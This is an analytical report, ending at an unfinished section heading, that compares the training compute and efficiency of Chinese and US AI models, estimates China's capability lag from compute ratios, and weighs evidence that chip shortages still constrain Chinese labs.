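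Both kinds of rate are useful for comparing Chinese and American labs. Frontier rates show how a Chinese lab's methods compare with the leaders' progress, while catch-up rates show whether the lab did better than followers usually do.

### Pairs of models

The table compares Chinese models with American ones of roughly the same generation. Where a developer has published a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on, the training compute estimate is 6 × parameters × tokens.

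| Year | Chinese model (FLOP) | US model (FLOP) | US compute ÷ Chinese compute | Quality of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | DeepSeek LLM 67B (8.0 × 10^23) | Llama 2 70B (8.4 × 10^23) | 1.0 | Good data; DeepSeek's model is somewhat stronger |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24) | Llama 3 70B (6.3 × 10^24) | 1.9 | Good data; V3 is much stronger |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24) | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) | 12 | Good data; similar capability |
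| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10^25) | 11 | US figure inferred from benchmark scores |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10^24) | OpenAI o1 (4 × 10^25) | 10 | US figure speculative |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10^24) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.4 × 10^25) | 9 (range 3 to 25) | US figure inferred from a rough cost |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (about 10^25, before reinforcement learning) | Claude Opus 4.8 (probably under 10^26) | Probably under 10 | Capability only loosely matched |
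| 2026 | Kimi K3 (perhaps 1.7 × 10^25) | Claude Opus 4.8 (probably under 10^26) | Probably under 6 | Both figures are guesses |
| 2026 | Kimi K3 (perhaps 1.7 × 10^25) | Claude Fable 5 (perhaps 3 × 10^26) | 18 | Both figures are guesses; Fable 5 is stronger |
| 2026 | Kimi K3 (perhaps 1.7 × 10^25) | GPT-5.6 Sol (no estimate) | Unknown | OpenAI keeps its figures secret |

In the table, DeepSeek's compute efficiency advantage over Meta seems to grow from nothing in 2023 to tenfold in 2024, just after the US government tightened its chip controls. The timing suggests the controls may have contributed, but the models being compared also became less similar. In 2023 both were trained on 2 trillion tokens and neither used mixture of experts. By the end of 2024 DeepSeek had switched to mixture of experts, while Meta still hadn't adopted it.

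The choice of which models to compare matters at least as much. Meta trained Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B on similar amounts of text a few months apart, yet V3 used half the compute of the 70B model and a twelfth of the compute of the 405B model. The first ratio understates V3's advantage because V3 is much better than the 70B model. The second overstates it if DeepSeek's real rivals were using their chips more efficiently than Meta was. Epoch AI thinks that the US models Grok 3 and Grok 4, from xAI, are probably inefficient for their size, and guesses that the same is true of the Chinese model Doubao Pro.

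Pairs of models also have to match in their training after pretraining. OpenAI's o1 has almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, about 0.904 on OpenAI's scale, which fits the common belief that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. But o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and GPT-4o only 127, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's disclosure. One unit on the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* equals roughly 25 ECI points, so ten times the compute adds about 10 points. On that basis, reasoning training improved GPT-4o by more than a thirtyfold increase in compute would have. Anyone who compared R1 with GPT-4o would therefore credit DeepSeek with the gain from reasoning training, which was OpenAI's discovery.

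R1 and o1 are a better match. DeepSeek reported results for both on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six. The main weakness of this comparison is that o1's compute is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10^25, assuming that o1 was built from GPT-4o and that the later training took comparatively little compute. Another informal estimate, based on the size of the clusters that existed when OpenAI trained GPT-4o, puts the upper limit at 8 × 10^25.

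If we accept the tenfold ratio, we still need to adjust it for time, because OpenAI released GPT-4o about seven months before DeepSeek released V3. Nearly all the compute in both models went into pretraining. If ordinary progress is 3x a year, seven months accounts for a factor of 1.9, and DeepSeek was about five times as efficient as expected. At 6x a year, it was 3.5 times as efficient as expected. At the catch-up rate of 16x a year, DeepSeek did twice as well as a typical follower, and at 60x it did slightly worse than one. Distillation could account for part of any remaining advantage.

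In January 2025, Epoch AI's analyst compared V3 with the models it had seen from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency. DeepSeek could be behind and still need only a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4o, because the American labs had also improved their methods since then. If efficiency improves 6x a year, a six-month lag means that the best American methods of the time could have produced V3 with about 40 per cent of the compute DeepSeek used.

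Prices made the efficiency gap look larger to many people. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, about 27 times the $2.20 that DeepSeek charged for R1. Epoch AI attributes most of that difference to profit margins. DeepSeek was selling access at close to cost, while OpenAI was charging what customers would pay for a model that had no competitors yet.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it released that year used less than 10^26 operations. This was the first solid information about the compute behind its recent models. Sam McCandlish added that many used considerably less and that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute Anthropic needs. He acknowledged that publishing such figures put the company at a competitive disadvantage, as IT之家 reported.

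According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about the disclosure, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other stages after pretraining. That makes the result more striking, because outsiders had overestimated the total even though their usual formula covers only pretraining.

The exceptions to "most" may be the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes his own estimates of training compute, replied to the post that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below the line. He thinks the larger Fable models may well be above it, and uses 3 × 10^26 as a working figure for Fable 5. These are an informed outsider's guesses, and Anthropic has confirmed none of them.

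The compute estimates for the Chinese models in the 2026 pairs are not much firmer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is easier to estimate because DeepSeek has published both the number of parameters it uses per fragment of text and the amount of text it trained on, from which the formula gives about 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K3, Moonshot's flagship, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), but the formula needs the number it uses per fragment. If K3 uses the same fraction of its parameters as V4-Pro and trained on the same amount of text, it took about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Either assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and reinforcement learning would add more compute.

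A Chinese model's estimated efficiency advantage over an equally capable American model is the American model's compute divided by its own, so overestimating the American figure inflates the advantage by the same factor. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, he worked out what would follow if the true figure were a quarter of that, or 7.5 × 10^25. K3 ranks slightly above Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis's index, so this comparison treats the two as equally capable. On these rough numbers, the lower figure would cut K3's advantage from about eighteenfold to little more than fourfold.

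The comparison with Fable 5 also needs a correction for capability. Epoch AI's first results for K3 implied an ECI score of 155.5, against 160 for Fable 5. At about 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, that gap corresponds to a factor of nearly 3 in compute. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, K3 used an eighteenth of the compute and was about six times as efficient. If Fable 5 took only 10^26, K3 was about twice as efficient, a difference well within the margin of error. The 90 per cent ranges for the two scores, 153.9 to 158.2 for K3 and 158 to 165 for Fable 5, just overlap, so the capability correction alone could be anywhere from none to more than tenfold.

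Anthropic disclosed nothing about 2025 or earlier, so the older rows of the table are unchanged, but its statement is a reason to doubt them because they rest on the same kinds of inference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet allows a rough check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $30 million, it cost about five times as much as V3's final run at rental prices, whereas the compute estimates imply an elevenfold difference. Prices per operation may have differed, and Amodei may have counted costs that DeepSeek left out, but the dollar figures suggest a Chinese advantage about half as large as the compute estimates imply, and an overestimate in the direction McCandlish described.

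Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. If it's right, Chinese models will look less efficient next to Claude than next to other American models, and an average across the US industry would hide the difference. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers it possible that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run. Like McCandlish, he still considers compute vital for research.

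Distillation can make training compute look too low for US models as well as Chinese ones. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months earlier, and Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 also learned from a Mythos model. If so, the totals for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also leave out the compute used to train the teacher, although Anthropic had to pay for it.

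### Tuning to the tests

The estimates so far assume that the capability scores reflect real capability. A lab can also raise its scores by training on problems that resemble popular benchmarks, which makes its models look more compute-efficient than they are. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a model's ECI score, tuning that adds 3 points without making the model more useful doubles its apparent efficiency, and an error of that size would be easy to miss.

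K3's ranking against other models depends heavily on the choice of tests. In the results Moonshot published for 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or the ability to act as an agent, and scaling01 points out that none tested long documents and almost none tested serious mathematics. When Epoch AI tested K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

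Before Epoch AI published K3's ECI score, scaling01 predicted it from K3's place on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The prediction was 158.3, nearly 3 points above the actual score of 155.5. Switching from one index to the other therefore changes K3's estimated efficiency by a factor of almost two. Moonshot may have trained for the tests, or it may have focused on coding and agents because customers pay for them. A single estimate of efficiency has the same error in both cases.

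American labs specialise too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a test that involved images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Tuning models to benchmarks biases the comparison between countries only if one side does it more than the other. There are reasons to suspect that Chinese labs do it more. Epoch AI thinks distilled models may be especially prone to it, and a lab that sells largely on price and published scores has an obvious motive.

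New versions of old tests give the most direct evidence. The AIME mathematics competition sets new questions every year, and people found the 2025 exam about as hard as the 2024 one. A model whose developers tuned it to the 2024 questions, or whose training text happened to include them, should do worse on the 2025 ones. In an informal comparison based on Artificial Analysis's results, Chinese models lost an average of 21 per cent of their score from 2024 to 2025, and Western models lost 10 per cent. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven.

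The same comparison with results from two other groups of testers found a much smaller gap between Chinese and Western models. In one, Chinese models lost 19 per cent and Western models 16, and in the other both lost about 11. The drops also varied more within each group of models than between the two. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B dropped only from 84 to 82, while MiniMax-M1 fell from 85 to 61. GPT-4o, which was already poor at these problems, fell from 15 to 6. The suspicion that Chinese scores are more inflated than American ones therefore has some support, but nobody could calculate a correction from these results.

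Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the ECI, switching to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*. K3's score of 155.5 dates from July, so an analyst who compared it with a score calculated after the switch could mistake a change in the index for a difference between the models.

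## Does compute still predict who leads at the frontier?

Compute still predicts which country leads, but it is a much worse predictor of which lab leads. According to Epoch AI, US developers have made every model at the frontier since 2023, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The United States also has roughly seven to ten times as much AI compute as China. Comparing the lag with the compute gap is a way to check the efficiency estimates without guessing any one model's training compute.

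### How far behind are Chinese models?

On Epoch AI's scores, Chinese labs' lag behind US labs in 2025 was about four months or eight, depending on which models are compared. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.0 in March, and Alibaba passed it four months later with a version of Qwen3 that scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 in April, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was still two points short of that in December. The scores have margins of error of two or three points either way, so small differences in score can change the measured lag by several months.

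The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US standards agency, NIST, measures the gap independently. In November 2025, its *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* rated Moonshot's new model the best from any Chinese developer but behind the leading American ones. Six months later, the *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put DeepSeek's new flagship about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5.

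CAISI's method resembles the ECI, but it rates the difficulty of individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. Every 200 points on its capability scale triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

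In late 2022, some experts put the US lead over China at three years or more, according to Chow (2026) in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*. Within days of the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, the lead appeared to have shrunk "from months to weeks". Earlier that year, a Stanford study quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* had concluded that China had "nearly erased any U.S. lead".

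Estimates of K3's lag depend on the index. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 ranked third, between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released those models 49 and 37 days earlier, so scaling01 put the lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI, which scaling01 calculated from Epoch AI's early test results, K3 fell between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

The gap seems to have widened again in the autumn. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and in early December it scored 46 or 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. Two days later, *AI* (Parekh, 2026) described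 the US lead as stretching to nine months, from between three and six. Both articles link the change to Washington's simultaneous action against chips and distillation. They may be repeating a single estimate, which concerns where the labs are heading more than any model they have released.

| Period | Chinese models | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Best at each date | ECI | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
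| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests that DeepSeek chose | About 2 |
| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | About 8 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI, as calculated by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| November 2026 | Leading labs | Dan Wang's judgement, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* | 6 to 9 |
| November 2026 | Leading labs | Projections by Ahmed and Parekh | Up to 9 |

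### Why the measures disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro came within four percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics competitions CAISI used. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. V4 Pro also scored 46 per cent to GPT-5.5's 79 on a non-public set of abstract puzzles, and 32 to 71 on a set of hard cybersecurity challenges.

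A ceiling effect explains part of the contrast, because no model can show a large lead on a competition where they all score above 90. But the lead is also smaller on public tests where scores could still rise. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 1.5 times V4 Pro's, compared with more than four times on the puzzles. Labs can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, which they can't do for a test they have never seen.

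CAISI is not a neutral party, since NIST describes it as a key part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly. DeepSeek chose which results to publish, so CAISI's eight-month figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's two-month figure.

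K3's record is even more uneven. It ranked first in WebDev Arena, where models build web pages, ahead of Fable 5, and it matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run fast. But in a joint British and American cybersecurity evaluation, K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). One of the tests measures whether a model can build a complete working attack from a known software flaw (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). Moonshot had published no cybersecurity results of its own. Any single estimate of K3's lag depends on how much weight web design gets relative to hacking.

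The size of the lag also depends on how it is defined. A backward-looking lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, and a forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if both sides progress at the same steady rate. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and scaling01 rates it at about 161 on the ECI. The overall Chinese trend would reach that score 11 months later, in March 2027, and Moonshot's steeper trend would reach it after eight and a half months. These forecasts assume that the trends continue, and both are well above K3's backward-looking lag of about five months.

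Even the direction of the trend depends on the index used. scaling01's fitted curves show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI, although largely the same models are used for both. The Artificial Analysis index leans towards agent tasks and short coding problems, as the earlier comparison of K3's scores showed, and labs can improve quickly on such tasks with reinforcement learning.

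Release dates also make the gap harder to measure. K3 appeared a week after GPT-5.6 Sol and before the next round of American models, which is when a follower looks closest. Labs also have stronger models than those they have released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models in July because of legal uncertainty over the models' cyber and weapons-related abilities, and adds that US labs' longer safety testing could hide another month of their lead. If so, the gap appeared to narrow over the summer partly because US labs were cautious about releasing models.

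The ECI and CAISI's suite are the best available measures of who leads overall, because they cover more skills and adjust for test difficulty. Together they support an estimate of a five-to-eight-month lag in 2026, close to the earlier average.

### How large is the compute gap?

Epoch AI estimated from customs records and domestic production that 72 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Those shares imply a ratio of about seven to one, which Wang also gives. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in December 2026 that the ratio between the top five US and Chinese developers was about ten to one.

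Other comparisons give much larger ratios because they measure something narrower.

| What is compared | US compute ÷ Chinese compute |
|---|---|
| AI compute installed in each country since 2022 | 7 |
| National totals, according to Parrack | 9 |
| Top five developers, according to the Institute for Progress | 10 |
| SpaceX's largest data centre and Huawei's at Horinger | 14 |
| Research compute spending, OpenAI (2024) and Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | 23 |
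| Chips produced in 2026, Nvidia and Huawei | More than 25 |
| Chips produced in 2026, all US companies and Huawei | 43 to 111 |

The production figures in the bottom row also come from the Institute for Progress. Hudson Institute reports them as 2026 output equivalent to about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips for the US and between 62,000 and 160,000 for Huawei. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall from just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

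The gap in total stock is much smaller than the gap in new production because China has relied largely on foreign chips, buying some legally, smuggling others and renting many more abroad. If Chinese labs had to rely on Huawei, they would face ratios of 25 and above instead of the ratio of seven they have faced so far.

Epoch AI's shares also count chips by location, so a Chinese company that trains a model in Malaysia adds nothing to China's 10 per cent. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad made up more than a third of the compute available to Chinese organisations. Adding a proportionate amount to China's share would cut the ratio from about seven to about four and a half. Counting smuggled chips that customs records miss would cut it further.

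A national total also doesn't show how much compute goes into training. American companies use a large part of theirs to serve customers, and a Chinese lab with fewer customers could devote more of its chips to research. The size of individual training runs is closer to what determines a model's capability, but it varies a great deal. By Epoch AI's estimates for late 2025, GPT-5 was trained with 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking but only about four times as much as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

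### From a compute gap to a lag

Suppose that US labs have R times as much training compute as Chinese labs at any given date, that training compute grows by a factor of g a year on both sides, and that algorithms improve by a factor of a. Suppose also that Chinese labs get e times as much capability out of each operation as US labs do on the same date. Then

lag in years = ln(R / e) / (ln g + ln a)

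The leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g × a each year, and the lag is the time the leader took to grow by a factor of R / e, the remaining gap.

Suppose R is 10 and g is 4.5, in line with the usual growth of frontier training runs. With no algorithmic progress and equal efficiency on both sides, the lag would be 18 months, far longer than anyone now measures. The shorter measured lags don't by themselves show that Chinese labs have beaten the controls, because algorithms have improved and Chinese labs have been able to use most of the improvements. If algorithms improve threefold a year for everyone, the same tenfold gap gives a lag of 11 months. At sixfold, it gives eight.

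Chinese labs therefore don't need to be ten times as efficient to stay seven months behind. Solving the equation for e gives

e = R / (g × a)^(lag)

For a lag of seven months, e is about 2.2 if algorithms improve threefold a year and 1.5 if they improve sixfold.

| Lag | Source of the lag | Efficiency edge needed (algorithms improve 3x a year) | Efficiency edge needed (6x a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
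| 1.5 months | K3, Artificial Analysis index | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 5.3 months | K3, ECI | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 7 months | Epoch AI's average | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 8 months | V4 Pro, CAISI | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 9 months | Projections of November 2026 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

An edge of around two is modest, and it includes more than better engineering, because distillation and uncounted chips also shorten the lag. Epoch AI's guess that distillation saves "several times" the compute would be enough to explain the whole edge. Rented chips alone could also explain it, since with a compute ratio of four and a half and algorithms improving threefold a year, the expected lag is seven months without any edge.

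CAISI's price comparison supports the same conclusion. CAISI looked for American models that were roughly as capable as V4 Pro and not much more expensive per token, and found one, GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper to run on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent higher. OpenAI's small model therefore came close to DeepSeek's flagship on both capability and cost, which is hard to reconcile with a large Chinese lead in efficiency.

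The result depends on several assumptions, some of them shaky. Frontier training runs may no longer be growing 4.5-fold a year, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations. If growth has slowed to twofold, a seven-month lag requires an edge of 2.3 to 3.5. The range is the same if growth is still 4.5-fold but the compute gap is 16-fold, as it is between GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, rather than tenfold.

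Faster progress has the opposite effect. A tenfold difference in compute corresponds to about 10 ECI points, so a combined growth rate of 27-fold a year, the higher of the two used here, gives 14.3 points a year. This is also the slope scaling01 found for OpenAI. Anthropic's slope was 18 points a year, or 25 with Mythos Preview included. If the whole frontier moved at Anthropic's pace, it would cover 10 points in five to seven months, and a tenfold compute gap would produce the lag that Epoch AI measured without any efficiency edge. Even if the lag stayed constant, the difference in capability would grow as progress sped up. Seven months is equivalent to 8 points at OpenAI's pace and nearly 15 at Anthropic's fastest.

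The calculation fits the average lag better than it fits changes in the lag. If the compute gap is a constant tenfold and algorithms improve threefold a year, a four-month lag implies that Chinese labs were 4.2 times as efficient as American ones, while a 14-month lag implies that they were only half as efficient. Their relative efficiency is unlikely to have changed ninefold in three years. Release dates and breakthroughs that one side made first, such as reasoning models, better explain most of the variation.

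The most important assumption is that algorithmic progress is shared, and it depends on the leader continuing to make progress. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) asks what would happen if US labs deliberately slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer distinguish between the capability China builds with its own compute, talent and data and the capability it derives from the United States. The sources of derived capability include smuggled chips, distillation, training tasks bought from American suppliers, espionage, returning researchers and the help that Chinese engineers get from American models. They single out distillation because it probably contributes a lot and is relatively easy to stop.

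Chinese labs' algorithms would then improve more slowly. If US labs stopped at their present level, seven months ahead, and Chinese algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold because there was no one to follow, Chinese labs would need nine and a half months to catch up. If they also lost their foreign chips, the compute ratio would move towards the ratio for new production. At a permanent ratio of 43 to 111, they would be 14 to 22 months behind even with the latest algorithms.

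### Labs with more compute that did not lead

Compute predicts the ranking of individual labs less well. In Epoch AI's table, Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI announced in February 2025, used about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP and scored 138.7. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini, released two weeks earlier, scored 141.0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a week after Grok 3 and scored 141.6 with roughly a tenth of the compute. Both of those models reason at length before answering, whereas the tested version of Grok 3 did not. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 is a fairer comparison because it doesn't reason at length either. Grok 3 used 100 times as much compute as that model but scored only 2.2 points higher, when a hundredfold difference should add about 20 points.

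Grok 4 may have led the world in July 2025, so it is a less clear-cut failure than people often suggest. It used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP and scored 147.4, slightly above o3's 146.8, though the difference is well inside the margin of error. Twenty-nine days later, GPT-5 took the lead with 150.0, using about an eighth of the compute if Epoch AI's speculative figures for both models are right.

Seven models released between July and November 2025 have both a compute estimate and an ECI score in Epoch AI's data.

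| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 3.6 × 10^24 | 138.5 |

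The models rank roughly as their training compute would predict. The two largest training runs produced the two best models, though the largest produced the second best, and the smallest run produced the weakest. But a straight line fitted to the seven models rises by only 3.4 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute, about a third of the gain when methods stay the same, and it explains a little under half of the variation in scores. Leaving out Grok 4 doubles the slope to 6.7. Seven models with partly speculative compute figures can't establish a law, but the results are what we would expect if some labs economise on compute and others don't.

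Companies with enormous stocks of chips have also fallen behind. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but scaling01's trends for the Artificial Analysis index put Google behind the leading Chinese labs by July 2026. Amazon took 177 days to match Claude Fable 5 with its Ergo model, according to EconoTimes. Amazon therefore trailed Anthropic by almost as much as China has typically trailed the United States, even though no export control was holding Amazon back. Some of these companies rent much of their compute to others, including the leading labs, so they train their own models on only part of what they own. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has the world's largest AI data centre, but neither of the two models ahead of K3 on the Artificial Analysis index in July was one of its Grok models.

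Many people conclude that algorithms now matter more than compute. Osmonbekov describes Chinese labs as closing the gap by being more efficient, and Anthropic credits better algorithms with much of the recent improvement in Claude. This can be true without contradicting the lag calculation, because algorithms can explain why all models improve but little about which lab leads. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, algorithms account for 54 per cent of progress over time on a logarithmic scale. But if every lab has the same algorithms, they account for none of the difference between labs.

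### Rank, lag and absolute capability

The unbroken American lead since 2023 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is one long lead rather than dozens of independent contests, and compute isn't its only possible cause. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so revenue is split about as unequally as chips. Wang points out that American labs use their revenue to hire the best engineers, including many from China, who come partly for the pay and partly for the compute. Compute, revenue and talent all predict an American lead, so we can't separate their effects from the ranking alone. Google's and Amazon's difficulties suggest that a lab needs a great deal of compute to compete for first place, but that other factors decide which of the labs with enough compute leads.

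Predicting the lag from a compute ratio requires an estimate of how quickly effective compute is growing. Under reasonable estimates, a tenfold gap in compute implies a lag of five to 15 months. Unless one side has a large efficiency advantage, this rules out both parity on broad tests and a lag of several years. The range is too wide to show whether the controls have added three months to the lag or none.

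Compute is worst at predicting absolute capability. K3 scored about 155.5 on the ECI in July 2026. If it uses as many parameters per token as K3.1 Pro, which uses 104 billion, and was trained on as much text as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 had used 25 times that much a year earlier and scored eight points lower. Someone who knew in 2025 that Moonshot would have much less compute than its American rivals could have correctly predicted that it would still be behind them in 2026, but would have been wrong to infer that it could not build a model better than Grok 4.

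Parrack expects compute to become a better predictor of who leads. As AI systems take over more research, a lab with nine times the chips can run more automated researchers and more of their experiments at once. It can also put more AI workers into the rest of the economy or, if necessary, the military. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If four American labs split nine units of compute equally and a single Chinese project had the country's one unit, the gap between each lab and the project would be 2.25 to one instead of nine to one. With algorithms improving threefold a year and no efficiency edge, that would shorten the expected lag from ten months to less than four.

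## Signs that compute shortages still bind Chinese labs

In November 2026, DeepSeek capped free use of its models, Z.ai missed a planned release, and Tencent told investors that its next model would take longer to train. If efficiency had fully replaced compute, none of these companies would have needed more chips. The evidence that Chinese labs are short of compute is strongest for training, mixed for serving users, and thin for experiments.

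### Rationing

By 16 November, users of DeepSeek's free app and website were hitting new limits. According to Yicai's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*, some used up their daily quota in under two hours, and a single input was limited to about 40,000 characters. DeepSeek also closed long conversations, which take the most computing power to continue, after a week of inactivity, or three days in some cases.

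Weekly use of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, rose from 15.8 trillion tokens in mid-September to 59.2 trillion in the week before the caps, the most of any model in the world (冀, 2026, *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了*). DeepSeek's service had also suffered at least five faults since the start of October, including a five-hour outage.

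The caps are evidence of a shortage of compute for serving users, but weaker evidence than they appear. DeepSeek did not apply them to developers who pay per token. It sells no app subscription, so conversations in the app use chips without earning anything, and a company with plenty of chips might limit such a service too. Efficiency may have contributed to the shortage, since cheap models attract more use. The new US rule on remote access did not cause the caps, because Washington announced it on 16 November and it took effect three days later.

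Other Chinese labs have raised their prices, which a company with too few chips could do to reduce demand to what it can serve. But the increases alone don't show how severe the shortage is. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports that even after them, most leading Chinese models cost between 4 and 50 cents for a standard task, while the best Claude models cost $2 to $4. Prices that low suggest that either competition is holding them down or the Chinese models need far less compute per task.

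### Delayed models

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that it was late partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Z.ai still hoped to finish training by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the release into 2027. Only this expected further delay concerns chips, since the delay up to November is evidence about distillation.

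Moonshot's case is clearer. It expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas compute. If each model takes a fixed amount of compute, doubling the interval implies that the supply has halved, so Moonshot may get about half its compute from abroad. That is plausible, since chips rented abroad make up more than a third of ChinaTalk's total for China. But the forecast comes from unnamed sources and assumes a complete loss of access.

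Z.ai has already adapted to the compute shortage. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and said a new design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Even if that claim is right, the company still wants to train a larger model.

Chinese labs are still releasing models. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in the same week as the rule. But a model released in November 2026 used compute that its developer obtained months earlier, so the rule's full effect could appear in 2027 releases at the earliest.

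### What executives have said

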